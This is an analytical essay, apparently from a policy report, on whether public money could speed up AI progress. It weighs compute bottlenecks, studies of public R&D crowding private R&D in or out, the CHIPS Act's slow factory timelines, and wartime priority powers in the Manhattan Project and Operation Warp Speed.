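Tadepalli's correction assumes that Anthropic could add research compute without paying much more per unit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, reports that the full 80% could be credited to AI only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Rental prices rose by only about 30% in 2026, though Anthropic sometimes paid more for capacity at short notice. So some correction seems justified. One employee quoted in the summary described being "now only bottlenecked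 on ideas & compute", because writing code no longer held up the work.

AI has eased shortages of some kinds of research labour much more than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the length of software task that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In the same tests, models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Experienced people who choose research directions may therefore stay scarce after programmers no longer are. A public programme that trained many more coders in 2027 would add the kind of labour that AI supplies most easily.

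AI researchers also need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu represent total research labor as

L = H + A × K ÷ c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute used to run AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. Once AI systems can do all of a researcher's work, buying more chips also adds researchers. If human labor is by then a negligible part of the total, then under Greenblatt's formula a developer would do best to use 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 45% for their experiments. Doubling the chips would then double the speed of progress without any new hires.

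Demand for this use of compute is already growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace. In that case, a government could stop worrying about the supply of doctorates, but each extra dollar for research would have to buy chips from the same factories already short of cleanrooms and memory.

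## Statistical studies: does public research money displace private money

Economists have asked since the 1950s whether companies do less research of their own when the government pays for more. Most of the best recent studies find that companies do somewhat more, often after several years. But many of the companies that benefited were short of cash, and could hire the people and buy the equipment they needed once they had it. Leading AI companies in 2026 mostly have the cash but are short of chips, power and researchers. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence for funding AI research that companies neglect than for funding more of what they already do.

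### Why a simple comparison misleads

Governments and companies tend to back the same promising fields. When biologists learned to splice genes, both had good reason to spend more on biology, so public and private money would have risen together even if neither affected the other. Public and private interest in AI also both grew after ChatGPT came out, which makes it hard to tell whether one kind of funding affects the other.

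Agencies also choose capable companies, which would probably have spent more on research anyway, so studies can overstate the effect of public money. Studies can understate it too, because companies often do research to win a government contract and so raise their spending before the award.

Prices cause another error because most studies measure research in dollars. When public money raises scientists' pay, as Goolsbee found it did, companies' higher wage bills can look like crowding in even if they do no more research.

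David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 results from the previous 35 years.

| What the studies compared | Number of results | Results in which public money replaced private money |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and companies | 19 | 9 |
| Industries and whole countries | 14 | 2 |

More studies found that public research money increases private research spending than found that it displaces it, but David and colleagues warned against giving this tally much weight. Individual estimates ranged from complete displacement to an extra private dollar for every public dollar. Results for industries and countries may look more favorable partly because they are more distorted by rising researcher pay and by opportunities that attract both public and private money.

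They explain the differing results by how easily companies can raise money. A company might rank its possible research projects by expected return and carry out every one that earns more than its funding costs. If it can't raise more money, a $10 million grant adds $10 million of research. If it can borrow, but only at a rising interest rate, the grant adds less than $10 million. If it can raise as much as it wants at a constant rate, it was already doing every worthwhile project, so the grant adds nothing unless it leads investors to charge less.

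### Comparisons closer to an experiment

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, avoided the selection problem by comparing small companies that narrowly won a federal research grant with companies that narrowly missed one. In a typical competition, Energy Department officials ranked about 11 applicants without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then made one or two awards. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore have been about equally promising. The data covered more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013.

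A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a company's revenue by about 15% and its staff by 19%, and it more than tripled the company's patents, counting often-cited patents more heavily. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that the effects were stronger for companies short of cash. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that a grant also raised the chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

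Larger grants achieved less. Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which doubled their weighted patents but had no detectable effect on revenue or staff. Too few companies applied to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, so even the patent result may be too favorable. For the first grant, the effect on patents shrank by about 20% with each grant the company had won before. Howell concludes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that awards to larger companies that win repeatedly seem to crowd out private investment.

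Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defense budgets instead. Governments raise these mainly for military reasons, not because an industry's civilian research looks promising. The economists predicted how changes in defense research would affect public funding for each industry, then measured how private research responded. They used data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and on French companies. A 10% rise in public funding raised private research spending by about 5%. Companies also employed more researchers, so higher pay can't explain the whole increase.

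*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses the NIH's rigid funding rules to estimate how public research money affects private patenting. NIH review committees each cover a type of science, while the institutes that pay for the research mostly each cover a group of diseases. An institute normally funds applications in order of rank, so a line of research can gain or lose money because of the competition its applications faced. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more private patents. Companies evidently build on public science, but patents don't show whether they spent more of their own money.

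The closest historical match to a crash programme is American research in the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed thousands of contracts and spent 10 to 100 times what the government had previously spent on such work (Gross and Sampat, 2020, *Inventing the Endless Frontier*). The published version, *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), found that the contracts helped to create clusters of high-tech companies and jobs across the country, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted permanently towards the technologies the Office had funded.

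That result is harder to interpret than Howell's because wartime officials looked for the strongest laboratories, some of which would have grown anyway. The end of the war also released trained people into an economy with few competing research programmes. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat themselves caution against generalizing too far from the wartime case.

Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* points out that any single programme may also be unrepresentative. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) therefore examines every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including the Defense Department, NASA and the NIH. It keeps only the changes that Congress seems to have made for reasons unrelated to the economy, and follows the economy for 15 years after each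 one.

Nondefense research had an estimated long-run return of 140–210% a year, but it drew in little private money. The accumulated value of companies' own research and software rose by at most 20 cents for each additional federal dollar. For defense research, the increase reached 85 cents after about five years, but the effect later fell to as low as −88 cents, meaning companies had less than they would have had without the extra federal dollar. Moretti and colleagues may have found a better result for defense because they measured a shorter-run response, or because other countries' defense research differs from America's.

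### How long the effects take

The delays are long compared with the pace of AI. The drug research estimate in the table comes from work by Andrew Toole that David and colleagues reviewed.

| Effect of more public research | When it appears | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More people working in research | 3–8 years later | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| More private drug research | 6–8 years later | David and colleagues |
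| More economically valuable patents | 7–13 years later | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| Higher productivity in business | 8–15 years later | Fieldhouse and Mertens |

Part of the delay comes before any research happens. After Congress approved more nondefense money, spending barely changed for about a year and a half, and it peaked after about six years. If an AGI programme started in early 2027 and followed the same schedule, its spending would peak in 2033. A government in a hurry could sign contracts faster, as the United States did during the war, but the people it paid would still need time to produce results.

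Cutting public research money can reduce private research spending by more than adding the same amount increases it. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 companies that worked on energy technology. By their estimate, an extra federal dollar led these companies to add 6 cents of their own within two years, while a one-dollar cut led them to withdraw 44 cents over three years. The sample is small and covers one field, but the finding is a reason to be wary of a large programme that Congress might drop after an election.

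### Do the results apply to leading AI companies?

The grants Howell studied worked best for companies that had trouble raising money. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round was more than 700,000 times the size of a first grant. A company that can raise that much is already paying for nearly every project it thinks is worth the cost, so a grant would mostly replace its own money. If lenders pulled back, though, even a large AI company might quickly start to respond to grants more like Howell's start-ups did.

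The supply of inputs matters just as much. In a model that David and colleagues describe, public research must displace some private research when the supply of researchers and equipment can't expand freely, unless public discoveries also make companies want to do more research. An individual energy start-up could hire a few engineers without affecting anyone's pay. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that supply eventually grew even nationwide, with a 1% increase in government research capital leading to over 1% more new science and engineering doctorates about ten years later. An AI programme that wanted memory chips in 2027 would not have such flexible supply, so displacement in its first years would probably be much greater than the historical averages suggest.

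Public money also played a far larger part in the economy that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied than it does in AI. Since World War II, the accumulated value of American government research has averaged 6.6% of GDP, slightly more than the 6.3% for company research. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is tiny beside private investment in AI.

This difference makes it risky to apply percentages from the older studies to AI. Toole found that a 10% larger stock of public basic research raised private drug research by about 5%. If that ratio held for AI, adding $0.5 billion to the Genesis Mission would lead companies to invest another $30 billion, or $60 for each public dollar. That is not believable, because the ratio comes from a field where public and private spending were both large, and public spending on AI is tiny by comparison with private spending.

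In the model that David and colleagues describe, however, a small public share makes it more likely that public money will attract private money rather than displace it. This is probably because a small programme barely affects prices, while a large private sector can put the programme's discoveries to use. This favors a modest AI research programme that publishes its results. It doesn't help the case for an Apollo-sized one, which would make up nearly 30% of American AI spending and might keep its results secret.

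### Three ways to displace private AI spending

A public project can bid against companies for the same chips and staff. While both are scarce, this is probably the largest effect of a project that adds to demand, but it would not show up in a study that counts dollars. In the earlier example of buyers who feel they must keep up, a $100 billion public purchase leads private companies to spend $77 billion more. An economist would record strong crowding in, although the higher price would leave the companies with 7% fewer chips. To see the displacement, the economist would have to count chips, experiments or researchers.

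A public project can also compete with private builders for loans. Many lenders limit how much they lend to one industry, and a data center builder with a government contract is a safer borrower than one without. If the government's contractors use up part of that limit, other builders pay more interest or cancel their plans. The effect on general interest rates would be smaller, because $100 billion is a modest addition to federal borrowing, which already exceeds $1 trillion a year.

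Public backing might instead bring new lenders into AI. Grants can in principle do this by signaling that a company is good, but Howell found signaling probably didn't explain the success of the energy grants. Signaling would matter even less for OpenAI or Anthropic, which investors already study closely. A loan guarantee is more promising because it moves part of the risk from the lender to the government.

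Finally, public money can pay for projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Agencies are prone to this because they want to show successes, and companies would often fund the projects most likely to succeed themselves. Howell's summary describes tax credits for "angel" investors, individuals who buy stakes in young companies. The credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18%, but they don't seem to have produced more high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the apparent increase came from insiders and relatives who would have invested anyway, but whose stakes now counted as angel investments.

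The Commission's proposed multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies carry the same risk. The likely recipients resemble the large repeat winners in Howell's study much more than the start-ups, and they already plan to buy all the chips they can get.

These effects partly exclude one another. If the government pays for chips that Microsoft had already decided to buy, the price rises only if Microsoft uses the money it saves to bid for more chips. It would be hard to tell afterwards how much private spending a single national project had displaced, because there would be no similar project that narrowly missed funding to compare it with.

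### Where crowding in is most likely

The case for public money is strongest where companies have little reason to spend. Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures show that American companies have on average spent about seven times as much on developing products as on basic research. In an article for the Dallas Fed, they explain that companies underfund basic research because the results are hard to make money from. In AI, such research might include the theory of why large models learn so well, or tests that every developer could use. A grant for this work is unlikely to replace a company's own project. Judging by the past, though, most of the economic benefit would arrive after eight years or more, which is too late to speed up AGI if AGI comes within a few years.

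Shared computing for universities is a similar case, because academic researchers, unlike frontier developers, are short of cash. Howell and four co-authors studied what happened at 22 American universities when federal research funding fell. The affected researchers' chances of founding a high-tech company nearly halved, and they published less, especially basic research. But they became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, partly because companies replaced some of the lost funding and kept more control of the results. The private money did not replace the open research that the federal funding had supported.

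Academic AI researchers who depend on a company for compute are in much the same position. Giving them public compute would still take chips from other users, but not many if the programme were the size of the training scheme described earlier. If officials scored the applications and funded those above a fixed cut-off, economists could later compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it to measure the effect of the public compute.

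Funding unfashionable technical approaches may offer the largest gain, though also the least certain, and the results depend heavily on how the program is designed. In 2018 the US Air Force began to let small companies propose any technology they thought it might need, alongside its usual competitions on narrowly defined topics. Howell and three co-authors found that winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, patent its inventions and sell its technology to the military. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. The open competitions attracted younger companies with less experience of defense contracts, but openness helped even among companies that entered both kinds. Officials who want to fund neglected approaches to AI may therefore get better results by letting applicants propose them than by choosing the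 approaches themselves.

Such grants can be small at first. At the high rental prices of early 2026, $150,000 would pay for about seven H100s for a year, enough to try a new learning method on a small model. Testing it at large scale would cost far more. The second-stage grants Howell studied did little for this step, apparently in part because the most promising companies didn't want them. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for a second grant, and a disproportionate number of those had already raised venture capital. An AI start-up with a striking early result would probably find private investors too, at least while the boom lasts, and would then compete with everyone else for chips.

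## Case study: the CHIPS Act and the wait for new factories

A research grant can put people to work within months, but money for chip factories takes much longer to have an effect. The best recent test is the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. In early December 2026, more than four years later, every new American factory making leading-edge processors had been announced before the act became law.

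Congress mainly wanted more chipmaking in the United States, for security reasons. If TSMC builds a factory in Arizona instead of Taiwan, that counts as a success for the Act but doesn't ease a worldwide shortage. So the case is good evidence about how long subsidies take to work, but weaker evidence about how many more chips they produce.

### Grants, loans and a tax credit

Congress set aside $39 billion to help companies build, expand or modernize chip factories. The Commerce Department could use up to $6 billion of that to support loans and loan guarantees. By January 2025 it had awarded $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The department pays out the money as a company reaches agreed milestones, so the company has to spend its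 own money first.

The Act also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping a plant that makes chips or chipmaking machines. Congress later raised the rate to 35%, starting at the end of 2025. Companies don't have to compete for the credit or negotiate its size, but they must start construction by the end of 2026.

The credit is usually worth much more than a grant. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in three Arizona factories. For a $20 billion factory, a 10% grant would be worth $2 billion, while the original credit would be worth up to $5 billion and the new one up to $7 billion.

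### Two years and three months to a final award

The Commerce Department took six months to invite applications and another 13 to 14 months to reach preliminary agreements with the four largest recipients. Officials then spent seven to eight months checking the projects and settling the terms.

| Company | Preliminary agreement | Final award | Time since the law | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 8 April 2024 | 15 November 2024 | 27 months | $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans |
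| Intel | 20 March 2024 | 26 November 2024 | 28 months | $7.9 billion |
| Micron | 25 April 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 28 months | $6.2 billion |
| Samsung | 15 April 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 28 months | $4.7 billion |

Some of this delay was probably avoidable. The department completed 18 of its 19 awards between the November 2024 election and the change of government in January, which suggests that officials could work faster when they had a deadline.

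Officials also had reasons to be slow. The Star Tribune reported that the department had promised to make sure companies were "not padding their models to ask for outsized incentives". To avoid paying for factories that companies would build anyway, officials had to study each company's finances, and they had 92 full applications for factories to consider. Congress and the Biden administration added other aims. Applicants had to show support from state and local governments and present plans for training workers. Those asking for more than $150 million also had to plan for childcare.

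The wait for grants may have delayed construction too. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, reportedly held back its building plans in New York until Congress passed the law. TSMC named uncertainty about its grant as one reason for postponing its second Arizona factory, and industry media gave a similar explanation for Samsung's delay in Taylor, Texas. Companies that are asking the government for money have a reason to blame it for delays, so these explanations may exaggerate the effect.

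### When the factories start making chips

Most companies missed their first target for production by at least a year.

| Factory | Announced | Construction began | First target for production | Later target or actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | December 2022 | 2022 | 2026 | second half of 2027 |
| Intel Arizona | March 2021 | September 2021 | 2024 | late 2025 |
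| Intel Ohio | January 2022 | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Samsung Taylor | November 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Micron Idaho | September 2022 | September 2022 | second half of the 2020s | 2027 |
| Micron New York | October 2022 | January 2026 | 2028 | third quarter of 2030 |

TSMC's second factory should start production about five years after the CHIPS Act became law and three years after the company's final award. Intel's Ohio factory and Micron's New York factory should start about eight years after the law and five to six years after their final awards.

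A finished building can still be a long way from producing chips. TSMC completed the structure of its second factory in 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the company would begin moving equipment into that factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into its third in September 2027. Engineers then have to get the production line working reliably, and each customer has to test its own designs on it.

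### Labor, permits and missing customers

TSMC's main problem at its first Arizona factory was a shortage of people who could install chipmaking equipment. In July 2023 it moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025. It wanted to bring in workers from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected, and the two sides reached an agreement only that December. Volume production began in late 2024, so the delay was shorter than TSMC had expected.

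TSMC's Arizona plant was easier to run than to build. Fortune (2024) reported that its yield, the share of chips that work, had overtaken that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* calls the yields comparable, which is the safer description.

Federal money can add to the paperwork. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned in 2022 that grants could bring factories under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund. Congress exempted some of the subsidised factories in 2024, more than two years after offering the money. The exemption didn't cover Micron's New York site, where the company wants to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands, so Micron still needed a review. It has also faced legal challenges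 since work began there. The county government said the delay to 2030 was to allow for a shortage of labor and supplies.

Intel's problem in Ohio was a lack of customers. It cited "broader market demand" when it postponed the factory to 2030, and in July 2025 it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more buyers. Samsung had similar trouble in Taylor until Tesla agreed that same month to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it. The AI boom hadn't solved either company's problem by then, because chip designers wanted TSMC in particular to make their chips.

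Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC brought its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to late 2027 because American customers urged it to hurry. The size of its grant hadn't changed. Intel received a larger grant under the CHIPS Act, yet its Ohio factory was delayed by five years, so customers' orders seem to have affected the schedules more than public money did.

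### Building in the United States and elsewhere

American factories also take longer to build. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average time |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
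| China | 701 days |
| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

The average time to build a factory in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 and China 675. The American figure for the 2010s covers only 22 projects, so a few slow ones could have raised it. The data also leave out the time companies spend getting permits before construction. Exyte, an engineering company quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, includes permits and design and finds a wider gap, with 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. It partly blames slow permits and says that American builders don't work around the clock.

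TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction, partly because of inexperience. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) says that TSMC and its suppliers have since learned the local rules and cut American construction times from about three years to between one and a half and two. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and no factory built at the new speed has started production yet.

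TSMC built a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in the same period as its Arizona factory. Construction in Kumamoto started in April 2022, with crews working day and night, and production began about 32 months later, in December 2024. The Kumamoto factory took about 11 months less than the Arizona one, partly because it makes much older and simpler chips.

Japan saved even more time on the subsidy. Its parliament passed the funding law in December 2021, and six months later the government approved up to 476 billion yen (about $3.5 billion) for the factory. The same step took 27 months for TSMC in the United States. The Japanese government had one project in mind and didn't have to choose among dozens of applicants. An American programme aimed at a few known bottlenecks might work at that speed, but Congress would have to accept officials choosing the recipients without a competition.

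### What companies would have built anyway

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, more than two years before the CHIPS Act became law, and began volume production around the time of its final award. The award can't have caused that decision, but the prospect of support may have helped. TSMC's announcement already referred to backing from the federal government and Arizona, and senators proposed $52 billion in chip subsidies a month later.

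The grant explains even less of TSMC's later growth in Arizona. The company raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, while the grant stayed at $6.6 billion, falling from about 10% of the total to about 2.5%. CBS News reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited tariffs for the March 2025 increase. TSMC mentioned both its customers and "needed government support". The second increase followed a trade deal between the United States and Taiwan, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the grant programme. In NIST's announcement, C.C. Wei said the investment would support strong demand from American customers.

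The tax credit may have affected when TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory. It did so on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline for starting construction. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the company gave no date for production there. A company that expects to eventually need a factory has good reason to start building before a 35% credit expires, even if it will install the machines much later.

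Economists have measured the Act's effect on jobs better than its effect on investment, partly because data on individual factories aren't available yet. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) compares counties that already had chip plants with other high-tech counties. It estimates that the Act added 15,000–16,000 jobs in the chip industry. The increase began in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. If this is right, companies acted on the promise of money long before any arrived, and the delay was shorter than the 27 months to a final award suggest.

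The Harvard economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich doubts that the Act caused all of this growth. In a reply to the study, *Comments and Discussion* (2025), he points out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers, fewer than 3,000 in total. The method therefore mostly measures how much employment grew in the chip counties, whatever the reason. The worldwide chip shortage at the time was an obvious alternative explanation. Chodorow-Reich found that chip employment in Germany also rose from spring 2021 through 2022, excluding jumps caused by the reclassification of some plants.

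The investment figures have the same weakness. Spending on construction of American factories of all kinds rose from about $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024, adjusted for inflation. But Congress also passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and these figures don't separate chip plants from battery plants.

Chodorow-Reich suggests that the shortage may have required new capacity somewhere in the world, and that the promise of subsidies brought it to the United States. This also seems the most plausible explanation of TSMC's case. If so, the Act was a success for American security but a poor way to speed up AI, because a factory in Taiwan would probably have opened sooner and cost less.

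The government's cost per extra factory depends heavily on what share of the subsidised factories would not have been built without the credit. At 35%, the credit on a $20 billion factory is $7 billion. If only one in three factories depended on the credit, the government pays three credits, or $21 billion, for each factory it adds, which is slightly more than the factory itself costs. If nine in ten depended on it, the cost falls to about $7.8 billion. Nobody seems to have produced a reliable estimate of the real share.

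### How much of the new capacity serves AI

About 59% of the direct funding went to projects for leading-edge processors and about 20% to leading-edge memory. That made most of the programme relevant to AI, although officials chose the projects before the shortages of 2026 became clear.

TSMC's first Arizona factory uses a 4-nanometer process that suits Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but AI companies have to share it with customers such as Apple, which expects the factory to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. The second factory will matter more because it will use N3, the process in shortest supply. In 2022 TSMC planned for the two factories together to make more than 600,000 wafers a year. If half were N3 wafers and all of those went to AI, they would fill about 5 gigawatts of data centers a year with Nvidia's Rubin chips, by Patel's estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt.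 That is about a quarter of the 20 gigawatts or so that the United States was adding each year in 2026. But these chips would arrive after 2027, since a new factory takes time to reach full output, and some of them would probably have been made in Taiwan otherwise.

AI chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC has reportedly sent the first batch there for Nvidia and other customers, according to TrendForce. TSMC began early work on its own Arizona packaging plant in 2026 without announcing an opening date. Amkor, which received a $407 million award, has moved the start of production at its Arizona packaging plant from 2027 to 2028. TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to use Amkor's services, according to Wallstreetcn's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026).

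Packaging was one of the worst bottlenecks in chip production when the department made its final awards, yet it received little of the money. Amkor, SK Hynix and Absolics, whose awards were mainly for packaging, got about 4% of all grants and loans. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana will stack and package HBM from 2028, using memory chips from South Korea. The true share for packaging is higher because some of the larger awards also paid for it, but a government trying to increase the supply of AI chips would still have divided the money differently.

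It would also have spent more on the companies that supply the factories. In September 2023 the Commerce Department opened a separate competition for smaller projects, costing less than $300 million, to make chipmaking machines and materials. Erten and colleagues found that two years later the department had not completed any awards from that competition.

### The stake in Intel and other changed awards

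In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's grants into shares. Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion factory award by then. The government agreed to release the other $5.7 billion quickly, along with $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. In return, it got 9.9% of the company.

The deal freed Intel from the construction milestones in its original award, so the company got money sooner but no longer has to build anything in particular to receive it. The date for the Ohio factory remained 2030. The government also gained the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business. The deal might therefore help AI developers indirectly by preserving a possible competitor to TSMC.

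Lutnick also wanted better terms from other companies and told senators that a grant of 4% or less of a project's cost was "more appropriate". Micron and TSMC met that standard by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced. But in June, 12 companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting for a final award, including the chipmaker Wolfspeed, which had been promised up to $750 million.

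Insuring chipmakers against a bust works only if they believe the government will still pay in five or ten years. Intel's award lasted nine months before a new administration rewrote it. Intel accepted the new terms, but a company deciding whether to build spare capacity for 2031 would have reason to give less weight to a promise that the next president could change. A law with fixed payments, or money held in a separate account, would be more convincing than a contract with one department.

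### If Congress passed a similar law in January 2027

The CHIPS Act's record can be used to estimate how soon new money would produce chips. The table gives estimates for a company that has its permits, assuming it needs 918 days from the start of construction to production, the American average for the 2010s.

| When the company starts building | Construction begins | Production begins |
|---|---|---|
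| At once, relying on an automatic tax credit | January 2027 | mid-2029 |
| After a grant at the pace of Kumamoto's | July 2027 | early 2030 |
| After a preliminary agreement at the CHIPS Act's pace | September 2028 | early 2031 |
| After a final award at the CHIPS Act's pace | April 2029 | late 2031 |

A factory as slow as TSMC's first in Arizona would open about a year later in each case. Permits could add more time. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* says they take 12–18 months for larger projects.

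A new factory would therefore contribute nothing within two years. Money could help that quickly only where a building already stands. TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to reach volume production about a year after the first machines go in, so a subsidy to equip an empty building might produce chips in 2028. The owner would still need the machines, and ASML and other toolmakers have already promised most of theirs to customers.

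Over five years, the method of payment makes the largest difference. The tax credit in the first row would lead to chips more than two years earlier than the grant in the last. But every company that qualifies gets the credit, including those that would have built anyway. Grants avoid this waste through negotiations, which make them slow. Congress could compromise by limiting an automatic credit to scarce steps such as HBM and advanced packaging. It would then have to guess which steps will still be scarce in 2030, and the shortages since 2023 have changed over shorter periods than that.

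By 2037 even a project as slow as Micron's in New York would be producing chips, so speed would matter less than whether the subsidy had increased the number of factories worldwide. Companies may cut their own plans when they see subsidised competitors building, just as they would if there were a memory glut in 2028, as investors fear.

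## Law and history: what a state can do besides spend

Without waiting for new factories, a government can order suppliers to serve one customer before others, approve a power plant sooner or admit foreign technicians. Some of these powers add capacity or make it available sooner, while others only move it from one user to another, which can help a national project without increasing the world's supply of compute. American officials used both kinds in the Manhattan Project and in Operation Warp Speed, the programme that produced COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021.

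### Priorities, silver and money in the Manhattan Project

From January 1942 the War Production Board gave each programme a priority rating, with AAA at the top, and American factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. According to the Army's official history of the system, Manhattan District (1947), the bomb project as a whole never had the top rating. It began at AA-3 in July 1942, like other military construction, and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. The Army was concerned that a higher rating would draw attention to the secret project. But from September 1942 it could give AAA to any single item that it couldn't otherwise get in time.

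In early 1943, for example, the project needed $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating. The project's AA-3 order would have waited behind all of them, so the Army raised its rating to AAA. By March 1946, the Army had used the AAA rating for just over $77 million of the project's goods, about 4% of its total cost of roughly $2 billion. That small share may have mattered a great deal, because a plant can't run if an essential part is missing.

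The Army's history of the Manhattan Project concludes that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. The officers who ran the priority system had reason to stress this, but the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) provides some support for it, noting that Japan's bomb research couldn't keep a high priority as shortages grew.

A high rating didn't always solve the problem. One Allis-Chalmers plant fell behind on blowers for uranium enrichment and stayed behind despite fixed schedules and AAA ratings. In August 1944 officials finally ordered about 300 machinists to move there from the company's main works. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, the project had more than 100 AAA orders, and each contractor insisted that its own was the most urgent, so the factory could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first.

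The Army also looked for things that nobody was using. Its electromagnetic enrichment plant needed so much copper that it would have disrupted the production of artillery shells, so the Treasury lent the Army 14,700 tons of silver instead. All but 67 tons came back after the war, according to Y-12's *Our Hidden Past*, a film from the site of the plant. When Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools that manufacturers couldn't deliver for four to six months, officers found them at an aircraft factory that was losing its contracts and stationed a man inside to stop anyone else from taking them.

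The silver bars and spare tools were idle, so using them didn't take capacity away from anyone. But the government didn't have idle stocks of everything it needed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how electronic tubes, generators and regulators remained in short supply at the electromagnetic plant. The closest modern equivalents to the silver are federal land and electricity from federal dams, but the government has no stockpile of high-bandwidth memory.

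Priority ratings got the atomic bomb plants their equipment, but only a very large budget could pay for so many plants at once. In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved a report that named four possible ways to make the bomb's explosive material. The government then built full-size plants for several methods before it knew which would work. No uranium plant was fast enough alone, so the Army passed partly enriched uranium from one to the next.

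### What money and authority did in Operation Warp Speed

Vaccine companies normally wait for final trial results before investing in large-scale production, because most candidate vaccines fail. Operation Warp Speed paid several companies to set up production during the trials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

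*COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) reports that the American government agreed to pay Moderna, which had never sold a product, $12.25 a dose for its first 100 million doses, and another $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. Regulators authorised it on 18 December 2020, and American plants had supplied 55 million doses by the end of February. Three of the six vaccines that the government backed still had no American authorisation at the end of 2021, so some of the money went to backups that the country turned out not to need.

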